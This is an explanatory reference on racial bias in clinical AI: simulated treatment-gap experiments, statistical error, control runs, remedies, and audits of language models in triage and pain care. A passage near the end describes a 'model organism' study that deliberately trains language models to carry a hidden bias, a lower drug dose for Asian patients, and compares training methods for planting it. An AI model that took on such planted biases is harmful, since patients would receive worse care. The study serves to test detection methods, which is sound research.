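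True-positive rates can also mislead, because they depend on correct labels. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that if the Compas records miss some of the reoffending by White defendants, the true difference in error rates could have the opposite sign from the measured one, depending on how much they miss. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data represent the population accurately but reflect real-world disparities.

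The most informative report of a simulated treatment decision would state the threshold and give the mean score and recommendation rate for eligible patients of each race. Readers could then calculate the pass-through and see how much of the gap came from the threshold.

### Error bars

With about 200 eligible test patients of each race, the gap measured in one run has a standard error of about 4 points. The injected bias also varies between runs. The experimenter sets the rates at 80% and 70%, but each decision is a random draw, so with about 806 eligible training patients per group, the actual gap in the training data will be between about 6 and 14 points in 95% of runs (this reference's own arithmetic).

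Comparing mean scores gives a more precise answer than counting recommendations, because a yes or no discards the difference between a score of 0.76 and one of 0.99. With the same test patients, the gap in mean scores for a model with ideal scores would have a standard error of about 0.2 points (this reference's own arithmetic). A real model's scores scatter more, so the advantage would be smaller.

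Auditors of a working model face the same problem, but they can't run the model 100 times on invented decisions. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a standard method, which applies a fixed threshold of 0.5, divides the difference between two groups' rates by its standard error, and corrects for the number of groups compared. Even without the correction, an auditor would need about 3,100 eligible patients of each race to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 78% and 75% (this reference's own arithmetic). The Boston cohort had 2,014 Black adults, including those who were not eligible. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites earlier work showing that estimates for minority groups can be extremely variable even when the whole dataset is large, so a non-significant result from a small group is poor evidence that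 a model is fair.

The runs in the 2022 experiment were not independent, because they shared patients and each Black adult appeared in the test portion about 20 times. Averaging 100 independent runs would shrink a standard error of about 4 points to 0.4, but averaging runs that share patients shrinks it less.

How much this matters depends on what changes from run to run. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate two sources of error in experiments that split one dataset repeatedly. Repetition removes the error that comes from how the data happened to be split, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which people happen to be in the dataset. O'Connell and Speiser also prove that random splits are less efficient than dividing the patients into equal parts and testing on each part in turn, because random splits test some people more often than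 others.

*Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) describes a rule-of-thumb correction for repeated random splits. It multiplies the variance between runs by 1/*K* + *n*₂/*n*₁, where *K* is the number of runs, *n*₂ is the size of the test portion and *n*₁ is the size of the training portion. By this report's own arithmetic, 100 runs and an 80–20 split give a factor of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, so the standard error would be about 2 points instead of 0.4, and a 3-point gap would no longer be significant.

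That correction would be too strict for a simulation that also draws a new condition and new decisions in every run, because this extra randomness averages out across runs. The remaining uncertainty comes from which Boston patients happened to be in the database, and for an ideal model it is small. With 2,014 patients of each race, the pass-through of 0.33 would have a margin of error of about 0.015 from the choice of test patients (this reference's own arithmetic, which ignores the effect of the training patients). The published result is therefore probably not due to chance in the sample, but the correction is the right default for researchers who split one fixed set of recorded decisions.

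Differences between hospitals are a much larger source of uncertainty. Under the formula, New York's AUC of 0.78 would give a pass-through of 0.24 instead of Boston's 0.33, a difference about six times the margin of error just given. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that repeatedly splitting the data doesn't add patients or make the sample more representative, and that a claim about new hospitals requires holding whole hospitals out of training. The sample size for such a claim is the number of hospitals, and the treatment simulation has only one, despite its 100 runs and 4,028 patients.

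## Control runs and tests of remedies

Finding the cause of the 3-point gap requires control runs, in which the experimenter changes one part of the simulation and knows in advance what the gap should be. Data from more hospitals would show how much the gap varies, but not what causes it. Control runs can also test remedies, because the experimenter knows how much bias there was to remove.

### Control runs

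The table lists four control runs for an experiment like the 2022 one by Adam and colleagues, who report none of these runs. The injected bias is 10 points in every run except the first.

| Control run | Expected gap | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment rates for both races | None | The procedure creates a gap by itself |
| Race as an extra input | About 10 points | The training method shrinks or stretches the bias |
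| Notes shuffled between patients | None | Race reaches the model by a route other than the notes |
| Bias against a group chosen by coin toss | None between the two coin-toss groups | Information about the group or its decisions has leaked into the test |

A control run with no bias in its data can still show a gap in treatment recommendations between groups, even when the code is correct. Suppose one group has longer notes, so chance associations between words and treatment spread its scores more widely. Both groups' scores average 0.75, but the standard deviation is 0.20 in the group with longer notes and 0.15 in the other. At a threshold of 0.50, the model recommends treatment for 89% of the group with longer notes and 95% of the other, a gap of about 6 points (this reference's own arithmetic, assuming normally distributed scores).

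Audit methods also need to be tested on fair models, to measure how often they wrongly report bias. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's prediction changes when a second model redraws a patient's X-ray as if the patient were of a different race or sex. On synthetic benchmarks, the test flagged 96.1% of biased models but also 22.0% of fair ones. If one model in ten were biased, about two thirds of the flagged models would be fair (this reference's own arithmetic).

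If the gap were 6 points with race as an input and 3 points with race redacted, redaction would have halved the gap, and the training method would account for the other 4 points lost. By this report's own arithmetic, scikit-learn's default penalty would reduce the effect of a race column on its own by only about 1%. But 54,432 word counts are enough to identify the race of nearly every patient in a small training set. The penalty then spreads the racial difference across the words and the race column, and the part assigned to the words carries over only partly to new patients.

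In the shuffled run, each patient keeps their race, condition and treatment decision but gets the notes of another patient chosen at random. If a gap between the racial groups remains, the invented condition may not be equally common in both, or a programmer may have forgotten to drop a column such as an admission number.

The coin-toss run uses the same notes but assigns patients to the two treatment groups at random instead of by race. Doctors treat 80% of one group and 70% of the other, and nothing in the notes indicates which group a patient is in. A gap between the groups in the model's recommendations for supposedly new patients would suggest that some of those patients were also in the training data.

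An experimenter can extend this run by adding a proxy of known strength. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* does this with a feature equal to the group (0 or 1) plus random noise, with less noise for a stronger proxy. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.74 gives an AUC of 0.83, so if groups are assigned by coin toss, the pass-through in mean scores should be 0.33 (this reference's own arithmetic). A different result would show that the training method distorts the bias even when the proxy's strength is known exactly.

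### Deleting proxies

The most obvious remedy is to delete more words. When Adam and colleagues removed up to 50 of the words most predictive of race, the AUC for race fell from 0.83 to 0.73. By the pass-through formula, this would lower the pass-through from 0.33 to about 0.16, so a 10-point bias would still leave a gap of about 1.6 points. Lowering the pass-through to 0.10 would require an AUC of about 0.68 (this reference's arithmetic). The pass-through and gap figures are predictions, because the researchers tested the deletions only on race prediction and didn't rerun the treatment simulation.

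Deleting a feature that helps reveal group membership can also increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) constructs an example with three features, two of which together reveal the group. Deleting one of those two and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%. An engineer who deletes words one at a time should therefore measure the recommendation gap after each deletion.

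### Adjusting revealing features

A gentler option is to alter a revealing feature so that it keeps some of its predictive value. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes this for lending. The method first divides a feature's values into regions and finds the region with the highest share of people from a given group. It flags the feature if being in that region is strong enough evidence of belonging to the group. An "adjuster" model then corrects each person's value by an amount calculated from their other features. The adjuster is trained to lower the highest share, with a penalty for large corrections.

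One of Sharma's tests used Californian census data to predict income. The census category "some other race" made up 29% of people without a high-school diploma, compared with 12% overall. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. At a middle setting, the adjusted feature lowered the highest share to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that deletion lost. Random noise strong enough to lower the share to 20% lost all of that accuracy.

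Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. The experiments measure how revealing a feature is and how accurate the model remains, but not whether the gap in decisions shrinks.

The larger problem for clinical notes is that the method tests one feature at a time. Sharma acknowledges that features that pass individually can still reveal the group when combined. In the Boston notes on married women, "family members" is 1.6 times as common for Black patients as for White patients, and "husband" is 1.3 times as common for White patients as for Black patients (both ratios are this reference's own calculations). Both terms would pass Sharma's test, which requires a ratio of 3 to reject a feature in the census example and 19 in the synthetic examples.

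### Training a representation that hides race

Adversarial training targets all the clues at once. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested it on BERT, a language model that converts text to rows of numbers, using notes from the same Boston database. They trained BERT both to fill in missing words and to keep an adversary from predicting the patient's gender.

The adversary failed to predict gender, but a new classifier trained on the final numbers could still predict it with an AUC of 0.87, down from 0.92. If a treatment bias had followed gender, this drop would lower the pass-through of that bias only from about 0.54 to 0.41 (this reference's own calculation, assuming equal numbers of men and women). Of 57 prediction tasks, the number with a significant gender gap in recall (the share of true cases found) fell from 13 to 9, while the number with a significant gap in overall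 prediction rates stayed at 25.

The results for ethnicity were worse. The number of tasks in which prediction rates for Black patients differed significantly from another group's rose from 18 to 24. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too weak for a model as large as BERT, because training an adversary of similar size wasn't feasible.

BERT is now old, so these figures are weak evidence of what a stronger adversary could do today. Testing with a new classifier is still necessary, as the 2026 X-ray study by Kim and colleagues showed. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that the goal is right for medicine, because it leads to demographic parity.

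### Using race in training and holding it constant afterwards

Another remedy is to include race when training the model, then set it to the same value for every patient at prediction. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind and illustrated it with data from a US programme for unemployed workers. They say it can eliminate proxy effects while keeping accuracy that would be lost by banning contentious variables such as zip codes.

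Suppose again that doctors treat 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients. If race is an input, it explains the whole difference, so training does not systematically put weight on "husband". The model learns a score of 0.80 for eligible White patients and 0.70 for eligible Black patients. At prediction, the hospital scores each patient once as White and once as Black, then averages the two scores. Every eligible patient gets 0.75, so the gap between Black and White patients is zero at every threshold.

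*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* gives the general formula, which averages the predictions for each group using the same weights for everyone. A model trained on redacted data instead weights them by the race each patient's remaining data suggest, and so reproduces the bias.

The result still depends on the choice of weights. Equal weights give 0.75, the mix of patients in the full Boston cohort gives 0.79, and setting everyone to "White" gives 0.80. With a threshold of 0.78, equal weights would deny treatment to every eligible patient, while the other two choices would give it to all of them (this reference's calculation).

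Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, prove that a method of this type, with suitably chosen weights, minimises error on fair data when the discrimination in the training data is direct and additive. Discrimination is direct if the decision-maker reacted to the protected attribute itself, and additive if this shifted the decision by the same amount whatever the person's other characteristics. The simulation of Adam and colleagues meets both conditions among eligible patients. Real decisions may not meet them, and the remedy can then fail in several ways.

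If doctors react to the word "aggressive" in the notes and not to race, the model learns to associate the bias with that word rather than with the race column. Holding race constant therefore leaves the treatment gap unchanged. Grabowicz and colleagues describe a similar case in lending, where a clerk who can't see an applicant's race uses the zip code instead.

The word "sickle" is a harder problem. If nearly all patients with sickle-cell disease in the data are Black and doctors undertreat their pain in particular, there are almost no White patients with the disease to compare them with. The model can't distinguish bias from lower need as the cause of the low treatment rate, so it still gives the word a low score.

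When doctors require a higher pain score before treating one group, the remedy produces a compromise between two treatment rules. If they treat White patients from a pain score of 4 and Black patients from a score of 6, averaging with equal weights gives everyone with a pain score of 4 or 5 a model score of 0.50. This closes the racial gap, but the data don't establish which rule was right.

Two practical problems are easier to fix. First, a penalty on large weights can leave part of the racial difference in the weights on the words, so the race column should be exempt from the penalty. With this exemption, ridge regression in the simple simulation gives the words weights that average exactly zero over repeated draws of the decisions (this reference's own derivation). Second, recorded race may be wrong. If 10% of the race labels in each of two equal groups are wrong, a true gap of 10 points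 looks like 8, and the weights on the words can absorb some of the rest (this reference's own arithmetic). *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing* provides corrections for such errors. It also describes an arrangement that a hospital could copy, in which a trusted third party holds the sensitive data and trains the model, so the insurer never sees the data.

A model that ignores race predicts biased decisions slightly less well, so this remedy scores worse when tested on the recorded decisions, even though it makes the model fairer. Grabowicz and colleagues argue that a fair method should be judged on fair data even if it was trained on discriminatory data. This is easy in a simulation, because the experimenter can draw a second, unbiased set of decisions for the test patients.

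### Correcting the labels or collecting new data

The remedies so far leave the biased decisions in place. If experts corrected half of the injected bias in the training labels, a 10-point bias would fall to 5 points, and at a pass-through of 0.33 the gap would fall to about 1.7 points. This would reduce the gap about as much as deleting the 50 words, while leaving the notes intact. The wrong labels are hard to find, however. In the 2022 experiment's training data, about 242 eligible Black patients went untreated, but only about 81 of them because of the bias (this reference's own arithmetic).

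*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool that helps developers choose a better label or decide whose data to collect next. AEquity trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the records of patients who share a label, such as "high cost". It uses how quickly the network improves to estimate how much data each racial group needs. A large difference between groups suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patients in each.

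The researchers tested the tool on the care-management data in which Obermeyer and colleagues had found that cost was a biased measure of need. When the label was total cost, the difference between high-risk Black and White patients was 0.47 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), or about 39% more data for one group than for the other (this reference's own arithmetic). When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The tool identified the better label with only 1,024 patients, 3% of the data.

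When AEquity guided the choice of which patients' chest X-rays to add, the difference in AUC between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The best results are convincing. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and didn't fall for White patients. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap narrowed while the AUC fell by about 0.04 for both groups. The improvement was also much smaller with a larger and more accurate model, where the gap for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) narrowed only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

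More data can reduce these X-ray gaps because they are differences in accuracy. But more data could widen a treatment gap learned from biased decisions, because more records of the same decisions would help the model learn the link between words and race. AEquity's check on labels probably wouldn't detect the bias in the 2022 simulation. Within each race, the simulation assigns treatment to eligible patients at random, so the treated and untreated have similar notes, and the tool would have no difference to find. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a distorted label requires producing reliable new ones, which is slow and expensive.

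### The clinical price of a remedy

The simple simulation has a serious flaw as a test of remedies. Its notes carry no information about need, so deleting words from them does not make the model's recommendations worse. Deleting the notes entirely would therefore score best, though no hospital would accept that remedy. With only the invented condition as input, the model would show no gap, and its recommendations would be as good as any that a race-blind model could make.

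The simulation leaves out the harm that Black patients can suffer when a clinically useful word is deleted to protect them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 Black patients have "sickle" in their notes and that 40 of those 50 need a strong painkiller, as do 30% of the other 950. A model trained on correct decisions, with a threshold of 0.50 and no other information about need, would recommend the painkiller for all 50 patients with the word. Without the word, it would give everyone a score of about 0.33 and recommend the painkiller for no one, so 40 patients would lose a treatment they needed (this reference's own arithmetic). Deleting the word would also make race only slightly harder to guess.

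A better design would base need on the patients' real condition. Clinicians could review a sample of records and judge who needed the drug, or researchers could use a measurement that nearly every patient had, as Chang and Wiens did with sepsis. The model would have to infer need from the notes, with no column that reveals it. Researchers would then add a known bias to the training decisions and test the model against the true need. The size of the bias and the strength of the proxies should vary separately, as they do in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. In some runs, the bias should depend on need or on particular words, because holding race constant can fail in those cases.

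For each remedy, the researchers would report how many patients of each race needed the drug but didn't get a recommendation for it, and how many got a recommendation without needing the drug. Equal rates across races would count as a success only if the remedy didn't miss more patients in pain.

This design also makes it useful to run a further control that shuffles the notes only among patients of the same race. The shuffle keeps the clues to race but destroys the link between each patient's notes and their need. In the 2022 simulation, it would leave the average gap about the same. In the richer design, the increase in the number of patients the model misses would show how much clinical information the notes had contributed, and so how much a remedy that deletes words could lose.

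## The same question asked of large language models

A large language model such as ChatGPT has already learned from a large body of text before a hospital uses it, so most studies of racial bias in these models involve no training. Researchers instead run a counterfactual audit, in which they give the model two versions of a patient description that differ in one detail, such as a race label or a name, and compare its answers.

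Auditing a language model is a different test from the treatment simulation. Adam and colleagues trained a model on decisions they had biased themselves, so they could measure how much of a known bias it learned. An audit measures whether a model already responds to a cue. It can't show where the response came from or what the model would learn if a hospital trained it further on its own doctors' decisions. A model that passes an audit could still learn a treatment gap from that training.

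Audits that compare two descriptions differing only in the race label also can't show whether bias survives redaction. Deleting the label makes the descriptions identical, so the model's average answer has to be the same for both. Audits of names and wording can show this, because those details usually stay in the record after redaction.

### Race labels

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) audited emergency triage by language models. They built 120 patient descriptions from the Boston hospital's emergency records and made versions of each that differed only in the stated race. Five models that run on a hospital's own computers (versions of Qwen, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi and Llama) then rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

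The researchers first had five copies of each model answer separately, and took the median. Changing "White" to "Black" changed the median urgency rating in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. The Black version got the more urgent rating 462 times and the White version 112 times (totals calculated for this reference). The models' answers vary randomly, so some ratings would have changed even with the same label, but random changes should give each version the more urgent rating about equally often. The uneven split is therefore better evidence of bias than the number of changes.

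The five copies then discussed each patient for two rounds, under one of four rules about who could read whose answers, and a final step combined their views. In all 20 combinations of model and rule, the final decision was on average more urgent for the Black version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. The overall average was 0.044, equivalent to moving about four patients in 100 up by one level (this reference's arithmetic). The 20 results come from the same patients and only five models, so they count as far fewer than 20 independent confirmations.

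Wang and colleagues use "laundering" to mean that each decision looks reasonable by itself and the disparity appears only when someone compares the two versions. When they prompted two of the models to explain their ratings, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

Their claim that every model has a discussion rule that amplifies its bias is less convincing. The average gap was 0.044 both before and after the discussions (calculated for this reference). Mistral's gap in first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four rules, even though those answers came before any discussion and the rule could not have affected them. Random variation of that size could easily look like amplification.

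As one remedy, they removed race words only from the input to the final step. This changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, because the copies had already seen the patient's race and their ratings and test orders reflected it. When every copy got a description without race from the start, the gap necessarily disappeared. Redacting a hospital record can fail in the same way if the doctors who wrote its assessments knew the patient's race.

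Other audits of race labels have had mixed results. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and found differences by race, housing and income that had no medical justification. In *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)* (2025), Xing and Gouliev asked five models to rank diagnoses for ten emergency cases, repeating each case ten times for each of four races. They compared how high the models ranked the diagnoses that experts considered most important. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant racial differences, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed two, Llama 3.3 four and Grok 3 eight. Ten cases are too few to rank the models with any confidence, and a change in the list of diagnoses may not change the treatment.

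### Names and pain treatment

The most careful recent audit, Young and Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found almost no bias. The researchers collected 58,080 answers in November from 17 models, some of them in several configurations. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The cases were six short descriptions the researchers drafted with an AI model and 50 that a clinician wrote for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. Each patient appeared as a man or a woman of one of four races, indicated either by a label or only by a name such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington.

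None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men was significant after correction for the number of tests. Six were significant under a weaker correction that counted only the tests within each configuration and outcome. All six involved race labels, and in each the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered a Black patient an opioid more often. On the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point.

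The null result for opioids is weaker. The data ruled out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in 229 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, but a difference of more than 5 points in only 170. The audit would therefore probably have detected a gap much larger than the roughly 9 points that the meta-analysis of human care implies at an 80% treatment rate. It could easily have missed a gap of 3 points, the size Adam and colleagues found in their simulation.

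The cases were also unlikely to reveal bias. An opioid was the reference answer in all 50 Q-Pain cases, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to White men at least 95% of the time. When a model offers opioids that often, a small bias against a patient rarely changes the answer, as with a threshold of 0.50 in the simulation.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they asked the same question again. On the typical measure, changing the patient's identity as well raised the rate of changed answers by only half a percentage point. Without this baseline, auditors can mistake ordinary randomness for bias.

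The choice of names can also mislead. Gemma 3 rated the other groups' pain an average of 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than that of Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the model would have seemed to rate the other groups' pain higher than White men's.

In a pilot, the researchers included the patient's own pain rating in the description. The models repeated that rating in 61% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. Real notes often contain such ratings. A model that copies them can't add its own bias, but it would pass on any bias in how staff recorded them.

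### Comparing the results

*Disparity Laundering* and the pain audit have quite similar measurements, but only *Disparity Laundering* reports a bias. Young and Matthews found that, with race labels, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher on average than White patients', with a median difference of 0.03 points. Wang and colleagues found a difference of 0.044 levels in urgency, also toward more care for Black patients. Wang and colleagues treat the consistent direction as the finding, whereas Young and Matthews look for individual differences large enough to remain significant after statistical correction. Both approaches are defensible, but neither result suggests that today's models undertreat patients whom a label identifies as Black.

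Young and Matthews suggest that safety training may have taught models to take particular care when a description mentions race. They didn't test this, but it fits the earlier research they describe, which found differences in pain treatment between groups defined by race and gender with GPT-2 and GPT-3, but not with GPT-4 and Gemini. It would also help explain why the lean towards Black patients was slightly weaker with names, appearing in 12 of 17 configurations.

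There are exceptions. Ahsan and Wallace added race labels to the Q-Pain cases and measured how strongly two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model favoured "yes" over "no" to pain medication. The smaller model leaned towards treating Black patients and the larger one leaned against it. By this reference's own arithmetic, the larger model's average lean would lower a patient's chance of a "yes" from 80% to about 77%. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites a study in which stated or implied race changed four models' treatment advice for psychiatric patients. Results for one model and one kind of decision are a poor guide to other models and decisions.

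The choice of model also made a far larger difference than race. In the pain audit, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for White men ranged from 6% to 93% across models. One version of Gemma 3 recommended that dose about 25 percentage points more often when run through an online service than when run as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A hospital would therefore need to audit the exact set-up it intends to use.

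### The wording of the notes

Wording has produced much stronger effects than race labels. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on four invented patients, one each with sickle-cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They rewrote up to 21 neutral passages in each description to express doubt, blame or contempt, but left vital signs and test results unchanged. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10.

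The models then chose among four treatment plans, which the researchers scored at 0, 50 or 100 points according to how much care they offered. The researchers repeated each test with 128 combinations of name, age, gender, race and, for the sickle-cell patient, sexual orientation. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the hostile versions. One hostile sentence shifted the choices significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most.

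The wording had far more influence than the patient's name, age, gender or race. The comparison isn't quite even, since a description could contain 21 hostile passages but only one race label. The sickle-cell patient was Black in every version, so race could not affect the result there. The thousands of answers were based on only four underlying patients, so they can't show how often the effect would occur across a hospital's records.

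Some of the rewriting changed the information as well as the tone. One neutral passage says the patient has eight to ten pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them, while the hostile version calls him "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor. The hostile version leaves out the medical reason for the visits, so part of the shift may be a response to missing information.

Deleting race words would leave nearly all of this language in place. But the language can cause a racial gap only if it is also more common in notes about Black patients. Even when a model responds strongly to wording, the resulting racial disparity can be fairly small, as in the earlier example of the word "aggressive". Huang and colleagues didn't measure how the wording was distributed by race.

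Extra reasoning before answering reduced the effect of the language but didn't eliminate it. Having a model first rewrite the description in neutral terms worked less well, apparently because the models did not reliably recognise the hostile passages.

Two other studies tested details that usually remain after redaction. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added 32 kinds of patient detail to emergency records, each in a positive and a negative form. Particular words changed how severe the models rated a case, whether the form was positive or negative. This is a reason to worry about redacted records, but since both forms had this effect, the models may just be sensitive to extra text in general.

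*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) compared the effect of directly stating a patient's social and economic status with that of giving a ZIP code as a proxy. All three models tested changed their triage advice in response to the direct statement, but only Gemini Flash responded reliably to the ZIP code.

| Audit | Detail changed | Main result | Does the detail survive deletion of race words? |
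|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Race label | Black version slightly more urgent | No |
| Xing and Gouliev | Race label | Differences in three of five models | No |
| Young and Matthews | Race label | None after full correction; slight lean towards Black patients | No |
| Young and Matthews | Name | None after full correction | Yes, unless names are removed too |
| Huang and colleagues | Hostile wording | Less intensive care from all nine models | Yes |
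| *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* | ZIP code | Reliable effect in one of three models | Yes, unless addresses are removed too |

### Where a model represents race

An audit compares only a model's answers, but researchers with access to the model's internal calculations can also look for where it represents a patient's race. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which computes a new row of numbers for every word or piece of a word. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a technique called activation patching on OLMo-7B, an open model. They copied the numbers the model computed for a sentence such as "The patient is Male" into its processing of a different text and checked whether the output changed.

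Gender was easy to locate. When OLMo described imaginary patients with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis, nearly all were women. Patching a single middle layer, with the copied numbers doubled, made every patient a man. Race was more spread out, appearing in an early layer and several middle ones. Patching one layer had a weaker effect on race than on gender, but patching several neighbouring layers together worked better.

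The researchers then used patching to assign a race to patients in 1,000 real hospital summaries, all about women with anxiety. OLMo judged "Black" patients to be at risk of depression 8.3 percentage points more often than "White" ones, though the difference varied considerably with the wording of the question. Stating race in the text gave a difference of 4.3 points. So a model's internal representation of race can affect a medical judgement even when the text doesn't mention race. But the researchers inserted that representation, and clues in redacted notes might not produce one as strong.

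Ahsan and Wallace also tried the opposite, switching off the internal features related to race. This worked on a simple task. When the smaller Gemma 2 model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the main feature for Black patients lowered it to 46%. With patient summaries and the Q-Pain cases, switching off several race-related features barely changed the models' answers. The researchers suspect that in these harder tasks, race is mixed up with medical concepts. If so, removing race from inside a model would also remove useful medical information, as deleting "sickle" from the notes does.

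### Training a language model on biased decisions

None of these studies measures how much of a hospital's bias a language model would learn. To measure this, researchers would have to repeat the 2022 design by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example would contain the redacted notes and the invented condition, with the biased treatment decision as the correct answer.

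The researchers should calculate the pass-through on new patients from the probability the model assigns to "treat". Counting yes-or-no answers would bring back the threshold problem and add the randomness that Young and Matthews measured.

The control run with equal treatment rates matters more here, because a language model may already favour one group before fine-tuning. The researchers should fine-tune a second copy on data with equal treatment rates and subtract its gap from the gap of the copy trained on biased decisions. Suppose the injected bias is 10 points, the copy trained on biased decisions favours White patients by 3 points, and the equal-rates copy favours Black patients by 1. The biased decisions then account for 4 points, so the pass-through is 40%, not the 30% calculated without the control (this reference's own arithmetic).

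The result for a language model could be higher or lower than for logistic regression. A language model already associates some words with particular groups, so it might need fewer examples to connect those words with the treatment gap. But a large model could memorise about 1,600 decisions without learning a pattern that applies to new patients.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this experiment. The closest is *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026). A model organism is a model trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods for finding it. Wang and colleagues planted three biases in language models, including one that makes the model choose a low drug dose for Asian patients. They drew the training material from multiple-choice medical questions and counted the training as successful if a model often chose the biased answer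 when the patient was Asian but rarely did so when the question omitted that detail.

Unlike the 2022 design, this study includes the patient's race in its questions, so the model doesn't have to infer it. It is also designed to plant a strong bias instead of measuring how much of a modest one passes from the data to the model. Its comparison of training methods would still help anyone planning the pass-through experiment. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left the models closer to their original state than training directly on the desired answers did, so the measured pass-through might depend on the training method as well as the data.

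*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) compares a small language model with the Boston notes it was trained on, in which nobody had planted a bias. Soetan inserted different races and genders into 98 sentences from the notes and measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "refused" and "agreed". Of 32 significant differences from White men, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word counts in the notes. For instance, "refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in White patients', but the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for White men.

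Soetan goes too far in concluding that most of the bias arises inside the model rather than coming from the notes. If each of the 32 differences had an even chance of matching the word counts, 21 or more would contradict them about 5.5% of the time (this reference's calculation), so the model's associations may be unrelated to the counts. The counts also use each patient's recorded race, but the model could learn what follows a race word only from the few notes that contain one.

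## From a simulated gap to harm to patients

A model that recommends treatment for fewer Black patients causes harm only if a hospital uses it, clinicians follow its advice often enough to change who gets treated, and the patients who miss out are worse off as a result. The nursing-note simulation doesn't test any of these steps. Evidence for them comes from separate studies, most of which tested other kinds of models and decisions.

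### Whether hospitals use such models

In a 2024 national survey, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their electronic records. About 45% of those, or roughly a third of all hospitals (this reference's calculation), used it to recommend treatments. But Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, says hospitals have adopted AI mainly for transcribing visits and for billing (Duff-Brown, 2026, *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy*).

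The survey doesn't show how many of the treatment tools learned from doctors' past decisions. A tool can also learn from what happened to patients afterwards. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which compares a patient with similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under each of twelve treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest risk. Unequal care can still distort these estimates, but the tool doesn't treat a doctor's decision as the right answer.

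Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% said they had checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% said they had checked all or most of them. These figures don't show whether the checks could detect bias in the labels.

### Whether clinicians follow biased advice

Hammaad Adam, who led the nursing-note study, also led *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on how people respond to a biased model. In 2021, the researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described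 the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group of participants got no advice. The other four got advice from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. Fine-tuning on 2,000 short sentences was enough to make the biased version suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice came either as a command, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or as a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence.

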